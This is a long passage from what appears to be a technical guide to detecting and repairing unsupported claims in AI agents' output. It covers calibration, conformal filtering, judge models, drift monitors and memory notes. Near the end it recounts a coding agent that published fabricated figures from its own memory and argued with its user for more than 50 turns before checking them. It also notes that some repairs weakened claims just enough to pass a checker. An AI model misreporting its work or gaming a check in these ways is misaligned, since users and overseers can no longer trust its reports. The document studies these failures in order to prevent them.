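A probe needs access to a model's activations, so only developers who run an open-weight model or work for the company that made the model can use one. An agent built on a commercial service gets only text back. It could pass that text through an open-weight model fitted with a probe, though this requires running a second model. Obeso and colleagues tested this approach with five models and found that it worked nearly as well, with AUROCs typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe scored its own model's text. But all five were open-weight models with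 at most 70 billion parameters, and every probe did worse on text from the larger ones. Probes would probably do even worse on text from a leading commercial model in 2026.

### True events that the model has never heard of

A check can also reject a true claim as invented. This is a particular risk with events after the reviewing model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. If the council began its free-bus trial last spring and the model was trained before then, its training data won't cover the trial, and it may flag the trial as invented.

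*TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable world events from 2015 onwards. For events from 2023 to 2025, the period in which the models' cutoffs fell, accuracy dropped and most models declined to answer much more often. One model, Sabiá-3, declined unusually often even for events before its stated cutoff. Declining is harmless, since it leads to a search. *TiEBe* tested only recall, so it doesn't show how often models make the more serious mistake of calling a real event fake.

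Models can reach a verdict on events they know nothing about. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) first asked a model about 20 events and excluded the 12 it already knew. The researchers then showed it false claims about the other eight and asked what it based each verdict on. Of the 240 claims later used in the study's main test, the model cited a specific remembered fact for only one, general knowledge for 122, a resemblance to familiar conspiracy theories for nine, and no reliable basis for 108.

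General knowledge is a reasonable guide when every claim is false, as these were. A model could use it to reject a story about microchips in vaccines without any information about the event behind the story. But the same reasoning also counts against true reports of events that would have seemed unlikely beforehand, which are common in recent news.

Telling the model to be more suspicious may make this worse. In *PhantomBench*, the models that most often declined to describe non-existent concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones. Testing a check only on invented items will not reveal how often it wrongly rejects real ones, so the test set should include true events from after the cutoff.

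The software can prevent most of these mistakes by giving the reviewer today's date, the model's training cutoff and any relevant pages from the log. If the log contains a page about the trial, the reviewer should judge the claim by that page and ignore the model's failure to remember the event. A single page can be a hoax, so for a surprising event the agent should look for a second source that doesn't just repeat the first. If the log contains nothing about the event, the reviewer should mark the claim "unresolved" and the agent should search.

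The agent should ignore its own estimates of whether a claim is true when the claim is about an event after its training cutoff. Stated confidence, probe scores and agreement among samples all depend on what the model learned in training, so a low score may reflect only the date of the event.

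## Setting thresholds and calibrating the scores

A claim with a grounding score of 0.81 or a stated confidence of 70% is flagged only if that number falls below a chosen cut-off. To choose the cut-off well, a developer needs to know how often claims with a given score are supported and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### From a score to a probability

A raw score ranks claims, but it isn't a probability. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes a detector that gave correct answers an average score of 0.026 and wrong ones −0.008, so its scores can't be read as percentages. Scores between 0 and 1 are easier to mistake for probabilities. In *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of six detection methods, one method gave most responses a hallucination score between 0.05 and 0.20, yet 39% to 69% of the responses in that range contained hallucinations. That method still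 had the second-best AUROC of the six, while the best-calibrated method ranked fourth on AUROC.

To calibrate a score, the developer has people label a sample of the agent's own claims as supported or unsupported, groups the claims by score, and compares each group's average score with the share that is supported. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

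$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert a_m - s_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ claims are in group $m$, $s_m$ is their average score and $a_m$ is the share supported. Suppose 50 claims score 0.9 and 70% of them are supported, while another 50 score 0.6 and 60% are supported. Then

$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times \lvert 0.70 - 0.90 \rvert + 0.5 \times \lvert 0.60 - 0.60 \rvert = 0.10$$

All of the error comes from the high-scoring claims, which an agent would otherwise release without a second look.

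The ECE depends on how the claims are grouped. If 80% of the claims scored 0.6 had been supported, both groups would be off by 0.20. But a single group of all 100 claims would have an average score of 0.75 and 75% support, for an ECE of zero. Small groups can instead inflate the ECE. With two groups of 50, even a perfectly calibrated score would typically have an ECE of 0.04 to 0.05 by chance.

The simplest correction replaces each score with the share observed in its group, so 0.9 becomes 0.7. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends two other methods. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as the raw score rises. Temperature scaling converts the score to log-odds, divides by a constant and converts back. It needs few labels because it fits only one number, but it is less flexible. A constant of 2.6 correctly lowers 0.9 to 0.7, but it also lowers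 0.6, which was already right, to 0.54. No such correction can separate two claims with the same score, such as C2 and a fully supported claim that both score 0.81.

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and five "decision models", which choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each. They compared each model's confidence in its verdicts with how often those verdicts were right. The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.083 to 0.187 for the decision models and was 0.157 for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts. Those verdicts included 69% of its errors, which an agent would miss if it rechecked only the verdicts with lower confidence.

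Among the decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, while the choice of model explained only 15%. A correction fitted to cited claims such as C2 may therefore be wrong for claims from memory such as C5. A developer who has enough labels should fit a separate correction for each kind of claim.

### When people disagree about the labels

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports that labelling claims by checking them from scratch costs about $7.50 each, so 300 claims would cost about $2,250. Labelling an agent's claims should cost less, because its log already contains the evidence. When the study's three annotators disagreed, a label of "supported" or "refuted" overrode "not enough information", because it came with evidence. A majority vote settled conflicts between "supported" and "refuted". Two more people later relabelled 50 of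 the claims using the original passages, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of them.

Agreement is often lower. In *VISTA* (2025), new annotators disagreed with the original labels of several dialogue datasets in 26.4% of turns. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), people reviewed examples that a program had flagged as possibly ambiguous or mislabelled, and they agreed on only 52.4%. The *DeepFact* checker's verdicts differed from another benchmark's labels on 36 of 200 claims, and the researchers judged that 32 of these differences probably came from problems with the labels. They were assessing their own checker, so 32 may be too high.

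Careful labellers could disagree about C2. One might reject "ridership rose 12%" because it omits the three trial routes, while another might accept it because the report is about the trial. A written rule for missing qualifiers would settle many such cases. For the rest, *VeriTrail* (2025) suggests recording the distribution of labels. If two of three people accept C2, the developer can count it as 0.67 supported when calibrating.

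Having a model supply the labels is cheaper but introduces its own errors. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) had two people check VeriScore's automatic labels. On claims where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. Calibrating on such labels would make the agent look less reliable than it is and lead it to flag too many claims. A developer can reduce the problem by having people check every automatic "unsupported" label and a sample of the others.

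### Rare errors and the cost of mistakes

Suppose 60 of an agent's 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the developer can choose between a sensitive check and one that flags fewer claims.

| | Sensitive check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False-flag rate | 10% | 2% |
| Unsupported claims flagged | 48 | 36 |
| Supported claims flagged | 94 | About 19 |
| All flags | 142 | About 55 |
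| Precision | 34% | 65% |
| Unsupported claims missed | 12 | 24 |

The stricter check has much better precision, but it misses twice as many unsupported claims. The sensitive check catches 12 more of them but raises about 75 more false flags, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false flag. If a false flag has a weight of 1 and a miss has a weight of 10, the sensitive check's mistakes total 214 and the stricter check's total 259. If a miss has a weight of only 3, the totals are 130 and 91.

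The break-even point also depends on how common errors are. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the sensitive check would be worthwhile if a miss were at least 1.6 times as harmful as a false flag. If only 10 were unsupported, a miss would have to be about 40 times as harmful. Developers should therefore reconsider the cut-off as an agent makes fewer unsupported claims.

With a calibrated score, the costs determine the cut-off directly. If $p$ is the probability that a claim is supported, flagging it is worthwhile when

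$$p < \frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{miss}} + C_{\text{false flag}}}$$

If a miss is five times as bad as a false flag, the cut-off is 5/6, or about 0.83. The 50 claims with a raw score of 0.9 would all pass, although 15 of them are unsupported. After the correction to 0.7, the agent would flag them all. A false flag does much less harm if the agent rereads a source than if it deletes a true claim, so a developer may want one cut-off for a closer check and a lower one for deletion (see "Acting on a flagged claim and keeping it out of memory").

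Published precision figures need the same adjustment. At one setting, the detector in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* had 85.2% precision on a test where three quarters of the answers were wrong. If 60 of 1,000 claims were wrong, its precision would be about 11%.

Liu and colleagues tested how well models judge whether responses match their sources. GPT-6 Sol and a decision model called Perplexity Decider had the same balanced accuracy, about 82.7%, but Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the responses that didn't match and wrongly flagged 3.2% of those that did, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. At those rates, Perplexity Decider would flag 71 of the 1,000 claims, 41 of them correctly, and GPT-6 Sol would flag 327, 56 of them correctly. GPT-6 Sol would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 16 times as harmful as a false flag.

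### Conformal factuality

Some developers would rather limit how often a report contains an error than assign a penalty to each mistake. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, which uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off such that, with a set probability, every claim the agent keeps is correct. When an agent screens for support, a claim counts as correct if it is supported.

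Suppose people have labelled every claim in 99 of the agent's reports, and the developer will accept an unsupported claim in at most 10% of future reports. For each labelled report, a program finds the highest score of any unsupported claim. (A report with no unsupported claims goes to the bottom of the ranking.) The program sorts these 99 values from lowest to highest and uses the value at position

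$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled reports, $\alpha$ is the error allowance, and the brackets mean rounding up. The agent then deletes every claim that scores at or below the 90th value.

The rule works because a new report that resembles the labelled ones is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 reports are ranked by their highest-scoring unsupported claim. There is a 90% chance that the new report's highest-scoring unsupported claim scores no more than the 90th value, in which case the agent deletes all of the report's unsupported claims. In the bus report, that claim is C2, at 0.81. If the 90th value is 0.86, the agent deletes C2 but also any supported claim that scores 0.86 or less. If it is 0.75, the agent keeps C2, and the bus report is one of the failures the rule allows.

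The guarantee applies to whole reports, not to individual claims, and it is an average over possible sets of labelled reports. With 99 labelled reports, the true success rate varies between sets around 90%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Stricter targets need more labelled reports, at least 19 for an allowed failure rate of 5% and at least 99 for 1%. At those minimums, the single worst report sets the cut-off.

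The main assumption is exchangeability, which means the new tasks and the labelled ones behave like random draws from the same pool. A guarantee based on labelled reports about transport therefore does not cover reports about medicine.

Filtering makes answers more accurate but removes content. Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. For biographies, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers from about a quarter to about 80%, but removed about half of the claims. On maths problems, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed only about 10% of the claims. The amount removed depends on the scorer. If it ranks many supported claims below unsupported ones, the filter has to delete those supported claims to remove the unsupported ones.

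### Whether the guarantee survives with retrieved evidence

Two studies applied the method to answers based on retrieved Wikipedia passages. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested two older models that searched in several steps. With a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of the filtered answers contained no unsupported claims, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% without filtering. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty, which counts as fully supported.

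In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) then let the model decide whether to search again, as an agent does. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Luna with a 90% target.

| Question set | Fully supported without filtering | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Fully supported, of answers with claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.4% | 79.6% | 62.3% | 88.8% |
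| Natural Questions | 65.3% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% |
| TriviaQA | 85.3% | 74.4% | 69.7% | 89.4% |

All three sets meet the 90% target when empty answers count as successes, but none does when they are excluded. On Natural Questions, the success rate is about 92% with empty answers included, but about one in six non-empty answers contains an unsupported claim. A developer should therefore report how many answers are empty and how reliable the others are.

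Part of the loss comes from the scorer. Rehman and Yeh multiplied the similarity between a passage and the search query by the similarity between the passage and the claim. This product measures relevance rather than entailment, so C2 would score high. The labels are also weaker than in the original study, because each model family judged the claims in its own answers. Rehman and Yeh also repeatedly split the same 60 questions at random into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The two halves were bound to resemble each other, so the results can't show whether the guarantee holds on new kinds of task.

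Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately violated the assumption in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*. They set cut-offs using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers by smaller open-weight models. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, especially at strict targets and on maths problems. In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and reliability again fell well below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored reliability but left many more answers empty.

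The guarantee holds with retrieved evidence if the calibration examples match the agent's new tasks, but can fail otherwise. Better scorers can reduce the loss of content. In Chen and colleagues' tests, small entailment models scored claims as well as or better than language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates how the model samples its answers instead of deleting claims afterwards.

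### Using the agent's own fresh output

GPT-4's claims were a poor guide to the right cut-off for other models, and ready-made test sets have the same weakness. The self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found makes the problem worse for self-review (see "Asking the model to review its own text"). For example, a reviewing model might give unsupported claims scores of 0.3 to 0.5 when another model wrote them, and 0.5 to 0.8 when it wrote them itself. A cut-off of 0.6 would then catch every unsupported claim in a test set written by another model, but miss many in the reviewing model's own text.

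A detector trained on labelled examples still needs local calibration. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, notes that more training often improves accuracy on similar data but makes a detector harder to transfer to other models, subjects and definitions of an error. The calibration sample should therefore come from the complete system, with the same splitter, search tool, prompts and reviewer, and be collected before the agent corrects anything.

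Random sampling is inefficient when errors are rare. If 6% of claims are unsupported, a sample of 300 will include only about 18 unsupported claims, and an estimated recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Labelling a larger share of the flagged claims helps, as long as the developer corrects for the uneven sampling. Suppose a check flags 100 of 1,000 claims, and people label all 100 flagged claims and a random 100 of the other 900. They find 40 unsupported claims among the flagged ones and two among the others. At that rate, the 900 unflagged claims would include about 18 unsupported ones, so recall is about 40 out of 58, or 69%. Counting only the labelled claims would give 40 out of 42, or 95%.

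### Two checks by the same model

A second check adds less if it tends to miss the same unsupported claims as the first. Suppose each check misses 20% of unsupported claims. If their mistakes are independent, $0.20 \times 0.20$, or 4%, of the claims get past both, so adding the second check raises recall from 80% to 96%. If the second check misses three quarters of the claims that the first one misses, $0.20 \times 0.75$, or 15%, get past both, and recall rises only to 85%.

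The second check also adds false flags. Suppose each check wrongly flags 10% of supported claims, and these mistakes overlap to the same extent. Flagging every claim that either check flags raises the false-flag rate to 12.5%. If 60 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, the second check finds three more unsupported claims and adds about 24 false flags.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far the mistakes of models from different companies overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one text entails another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, then $k$ models are worth

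$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, against 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies.

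People also disagreed on some of the items counted as errors, so the right answer to those was debatable. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but no current-generation models, so the exact figures may be different today.

A second model is more useful for the cases where the first is unsure. Liu and colleagues had the most accurate decision model settle most cases and pass its least confident ones to the next model. This raised balanced accuracy on source-matching from 82.7% to 84.6%, while a majority vote of three models did worse than the best one alone. Passing cases on didn't help with contradictions within a text. Combining checks that use different evidence is likely to help more. A search of the log for C1 and a request for the address in C4 are unlikely to fail together,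 whereas a model prompted twice about C3 may read "coincided with" as "caused" both times.

### After a model update

Calibration goes out of date when the scoring model changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each. Replacing the old Mistral model with the new one would have changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%.

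Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways the scores can change. If all scores have shifted but their order is much the same, refitting the correction is enough. If the order has changed, no correction to the old scores can recover the new ones, so the developer has to score everything again. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the developer should not use the new version for that task. To tell these cases apart, they propose running about 200 test calls on fixed examples before the new version scores anything that matters. The examples should match the agent's task, because the Mistral model that failed on proposals still worked on code reviews.

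A provider may also update a model without telling anyone, so a sudden rise in flags could mean either that the agent has become worse or that the check has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the current scoring model regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples. The examples and their labels never change, so if the gap between the model's scores and the human labels changes, the scoring model must have changed.

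Repeatedly testing that gap creates false alarms. When an ordinary significance test at the 5% level was repeated after every new score, it gave an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a test that works like a series of fair bets against the hypothesis of no change, starting with a stake of 1. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often someone checks it. The test detected a real version change in all 60 runs.

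The developer also needs new labels, because fixed examples can't show whether the agent's tasks have changed. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people label about 300 items a week, including some that the model rejected. The model's score must be no more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's. If it falls short, the developers retune the model and review the new version by hand before using it.

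### Monitoring without labels

A developer without fresh labels can instead watch for changes in a model's behaviour. Mousist (2026) tested this in *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents*, using a model that estimates how much of a thermal satellite image shows water, cloud, land and three other classes. The monitor prompted the model for the same estimates in six different wordings and measured how much the answers differed.

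A single disagreement means little, so the monitor keeps a running total for each class:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.25)$$

Here $z_t$ is the disagreement on image $t$, in standard deviations above its normal level. The total stays near zero under ordinary variation and grows when disagreement stays high. Mousist set the alarm at 14.54, a level that the total for any class would reach in only 5% of simulated runs on undamaged images. If disagreement stayed one standard deviation above normal, the alarm would go off after 20 images.

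Mousist then gradually degraded the images. When stripes were added, the monitor raised alarms for three classes, and the model's errors had increased for all three. For ice and snow, the average error rose from 2.7 to 20.3 percentage points. The monitor raised no alarm for clouds, although the error there rose from 12.8 to 15.0 points. When the images were blurred, the monitor raised alarms for five classes, including ice and snow, where the error had fallen slightly. The test covered one small model and images from only 15 scenes.

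A text agent could use the same method by checking each claim with several versions of its checking prompt and tracking how often the answers disagree for causal claims, figures and other kinds of claim separately. An alarm is a reason to label a new sample of claims. Like semantic entropy, though, the method can't detect an error that every answer repeats, so a lack of alarms doesn't justify ending the labelling.

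## Acting on a flagged claim and keeping it out of memory

When a check flags a claim, the agent can look for evidence, narrow the claim to what the evidence supports, mark it as unverified, delete it, or hand it to a person. The choice can also affect later tasks, because an agent with a memory may save the claim as a note.

### Choosing a repair

The agent should usually look for evidence first, because the flag may be wrong and an unsupported claim may still be true. If the evidence supports only part of the claim, the agent should narrow it to that part. If a search finds no evidence for or against a claim that the user needs, the agent can keep it but should say in the same sentence that it is unconfirmed. The agent should correct a claim that the evidence contradicts, or delete it if there is nothing true to put in its place. A person should decide when a mistake would be serious or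 hard to undo, when good sources disagree, or when the agent can't open the evidence.

Deleting a claim needs stronger grounds than rechecking it. If deleting a supported claim is as bad as releasing an unsupported one, then by the formula in the previous section, the agent should delete a claim only if it is still less than 50% likely to be supported after the search.

Suppose the agent writing the bus report reads the other 28 pages of the evaluation and finds nothing more about causes or other routes. A new search returns no university study, and a census table gives the town's population as 91,300.

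| Claim | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C1: "I read the council's evaluation in full" | Open the other 28 pages | "I opened all 40 pages" |
| C2: "ridership rose 12%" | Narrow | "On the three trial routes, ridership rose 12%" |
| C3: "free fares caused the rise" | Narrow | "The rise coincided with free fares" |
| C4: "a university study found the same" | Search, then delete | The report mentions that the search found no study |
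| C5: "the town has about 90,000 people" | Look it up | The claim stays and cites the census table |
| C6: "in my experience advising councils, such trials are popular" | Delete | Nothing replaces it |

The corrected report reads:

> I opened all 40 pages of the council's evaluation, and they do not settle whether the trial worked. Ridership on the three trial routes rose 12% after buses became free (source 1), but the evaluation does not show that free fares caused the rise. I searched for a university study of the trial and found none. The town has about 90,000 people (source 2).

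Source 2 is now the census table. The sentence about cause needs its second half, because many readers would otherwise assume that free fares caused the rise. The agent also removed "It is an inspiring story", which depended on the trial having worked. The new text contains new claims, such as the one about searching for a study, so the agent has to run its checks again before releasing it.

If the other 28 pages had failed to load, the agent would have to write "I opened 12 of the evaluation's 40 pages" and could not describe what the whole evaluation shows. If it could not look up the population, it could write "about 90,000 people, a figure I recalled and have not checked" or leave the figure out.

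### Research and revision

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, introduced a method for researching and revising a text to repair it. A language model writes questions covering everything in the text that needs evidence. The program searches the web for each question and keeps the most relevant passage. The model then compares the answer implied by the text with the one implied by the passage. If they differ, the model picks out the words to change and rewrites them.

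In one example, a text states that the nostrils take turns during sleep, switching about every 45 minutes. The search finds an article that gives about two hours, so the model changes only the number. The program rejects any edit longer than 50 characters or half the length of the text.

On answers that Google's PaLM model wrote to factual questions, RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4% and preserved the original intent in 90% of answers. An earlier editor, EFEC, raised the share to 48.3% with the same evidence but preserved the intent in only 16%, often because it cut a passage down to one sentence. Huang (2026) uses this comparison in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* to argue that tests of a repair method should report how much supported content survives as well as how much support the method adds.

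RARR tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for. It would probably leave C4 in place, because no passage would contradict the existence of a university study. An agent that uses RARR therefore needs an extra step to mark or delete such claims.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own draft without a search tool. The model writes questions to test the draft's claims, answers them, and rewrites the draft to fit the answers. In one example, a draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. Asked separately where Clinton was born, the model answers Chicago, and the final list leaves her out.

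The method worked better when the model answered the questions without its draft in the context, because models tend to repeat mistakes that appear there. Open questions such as "Where was Clinton born?" also worked better than yes-or-no questions, perhaps because the model tends to answer yes whether or not the claim in the question is true.

The test used Llama 65B, an early open-weight model. About 17% of the names in its lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. The best version of the method raised the share of correct names to 36%. It cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but also cut the average number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

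The loss was smaller for biographies, where the share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4% while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. On average, a biography therefore lost nearly four unsupported facts and about half a supported one.

The method can correct a slip when the model knows the right answer, but it can't correct C5 if the model recalls the same wrong population both times.

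### Correcting without outside evidence

More recent studies show that asking a model to reconsider can do more harm than good. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models revise their answers without new evidence. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. If a share $A$ of the first answers is right, and the model fixes a share $R$ of the wrong answers but spoils a share $H$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

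$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH$$

On the reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers but changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, an agent that revised all of its 1,000 claims, 60 of them unsupported, would correct 21 of the unsupported claims and introduce errors into about 51 of the supported ones.

Revising only flagged claims changes the ratio of claims fixed to claims spoiled. The sensitive check in the previous section flagged 48 of the 60 unsupported claims and 94 supported ones. At the same rates, revision would fix about 17 claims and spoil 5. But telling a model that a check flagged its claim may make it more likely to change the claim, which would raise both rates.

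*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to revision without outside evidence. On logic problems where a model can test its answer against explicit rules, revision removed an average of 66% of errors across five models and changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, it changed up to 13% from right to wrong. In a word game with no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns and scored lower. Most factual claims in a research report can't be tested against explicit rules, so the agent needs a source to check them.

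When the agent already has the evidence, the repair prompt should state what the evidence shows. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) examined a model that misread its own tool output while playing games. A note stating the missed fact improved the model's next step, but five sentences of advice to check did not. For C2, a useful prompt would be "The 12% figure covers only the three trial routes", while "Check C2 again" might change nothing. Over whole games, however, a package that included such notes brought no detectable gain.

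A model also has to be capable enough to make the repair. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini removed about a third of its fabrications when the researchers showed it its errors. Llama 3.2 3B did not measurably improve on any kind of error and introduced new contradictions at about twice the rate of the other models.

### Repairs that go wrong

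In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined repairs claim by claim. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1 mini split the answers into claims and compared each with passages from medical guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1 mini rejected, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran each question 12 times, using four search settings, and reviewed all 606 claims rejected in the first round.

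Only 47% of the claims the checker rejected were real errors. With repeats merged, the checker had caught 59 distinct errors, and the system fully corrected 38 of them. The checker had also wrongly rejected 75 distinct claims. The system turned 15 of these into errors and weakened another 17. Of the 49 real errors that the checker still rejected in the final answers, the repairs had introduced 17.

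The researchers report that 1.7% of final answers contained a real error, but this counts only errors in claims that the checker still rejected. A doctor's review of 100 accepted claims implied that about 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274, with a margin of error from 95 to 963. An answer that passes the check may therefore still need correcting.

Misleading evidence can lead a model to replace one unsupported claim with another. In a correct statement about which network had aired a television series, RARR replaced NBC with MeTV because it found a page about reruns. When the step that tests for disagreement was switched off, it also changed a claim about how a starfish had reached the Great Barrier Reef, using a passage that did not mention the starfish. The agent should therefore edit a claim only if the passage contradicts or limits it, and score the new wording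 as it would any other claim.

A correct edit can also leave the text inconsistent. RARR corrected the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. After changing a claim, the agent has to reread every sentence that depends on it.

Some repairs succeed only because the new sentence is too vague for anything to contradict. Masimov and colleagues found 18 distinct claims that had support in outside sources but not in the guidelines, and the system weakened 11 of them until the checker no longer flagged them. A good repair usually narrows the claim by adding a detail from the evidence, as "on the three trial routes" does for C2. The agent should treat a repair as suspect if it only removes details or adds "may".

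Repair can also go on indefinitely, as when GPT-5 nano kept proposing web addresses that a tool had already flagged. A limit of two or three rounds is reasonable. At the limit, the agent should mark the claim as unverified, delete it or send it to a person. It should never release the latest wording just because the rounds have run out.

Deleting flagged claims can remove true content, as strict cut-offs do. If the agent keeps each deleted claim in the log with the reason for deleting it, a person can restore the claim and the developer can measure how much true content the agent loses.

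Human reviewers can't check everything, but disagreement between two checkers can help them choose which claims to review. Masimov and colleagues had a second model judge a sample of the claims the first had accepted. The doctor found 3 errors in the 11 claims the second model disputed and 2 in 89 of the others. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to make disputed claims a sensible place to start.

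### How a guess becomes a fact

A claim that the agent saves as a note can do more harm than one in a report. A later session may read the note without seeing what evidence, if any, supported it, and treat the claim as established. Lita's memory failed because of a software bug, but notes can also be wrong when the software works.

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied agents built on Reflexion, a 2023 design in which an agent that fails a task writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. They call false reflections that persist across attempts "memory confabulation". They analysed existing logs of a GPT-3.5 Turbo agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They counted a task as stuck if at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones.

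None of the 121 reflections from the 16 stuck tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation repeated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

Dixit and colleagues then replaced the agent's open-ended self-diagnosis with facts from the log. A program extracted the task, the actions that had no effect and the actions the agent had repeated in a loop, and put them in the prompt for the next reflection. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average share of near-copies fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts.

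The result for solved tasks is less impressive than it looks. The agent solved 2 of the 16 tasks when its memory was wiped before each attempt. GPT-4o mini, with ordinary reflections, named the right object every time but also solved only 2, so accurate notes evidently can't make up for a lack of skill. The baseline is also unclear, because the paper counts none of the tasks as solved by the original agent but lists how many attempts it took to solve each one.

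The best evidence that a false note can be worse than no note comes from only two tasks. The agent needed seven and eight attempts to solve them with its reflections, but solved both on its first attempt without memory.

Blake Crosley's *The Fabrication Firewall* (2026) describes a case in which an agent published its own false notes. In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had access to several publishing services. In one session, it divided file sizes by four to estimate how many tokens it had processed, and saved the estimates in its memory file. It treated them as verified facts in the next session and published them. In a later session, it found the figures in both the memory file and the published articles, and took the match as confirmation.

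Over three days, the claims became more extreme. The agent said that a session had processed 12 million tokens, when it had processed 196,626. When the user challenged the figures, the agent argued for more than 50 turns before running a command to check them. This is one author's account, based on a report posted on GitHub, so it shows how such a loop can develop but not how common it is.

Crosley recommends blocking every command that publishes something until a person approves it, even if the agent believes the content is accurate. This would probably have kept the figures off public sites. But Crosley's scheme automatically approves changes to local files, so the guess would still have entered the memory file and misled later sessions.

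Unsupported notes also appear in ordinary use. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 notes that two memory systems had written about conversations. They found that 17% to 21% lacked adequate support, even after a search of the earlier conversation. When three models decided which notes to save, they accepted 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones. The reference labels also came from models, so the exact rates are uncertain.

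Many of these errors come from joining true facts in a way the evidence doesn't support. The claim "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence for the move, the job and the connection between them. A note that free fares raised ridership by 12% would have the same fault as C3.

A checker can also be too strict. Of the notes that seemed unsupported by their cited passages, about 60% had support elsewhere in the conversation. The agent should therefore search the whole conversation log before rejecting a note, because losing a true note can also harm later answers.

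### Rules for notes

These failures suggest storing every note with its source, its date and the result of its check. The bus agent's notes might look like this:

| Note | Source | Date | Check status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ridership on the three trial routes rose 12%" | Council's evaluation, page 9 | Read on 2 March | Supported |
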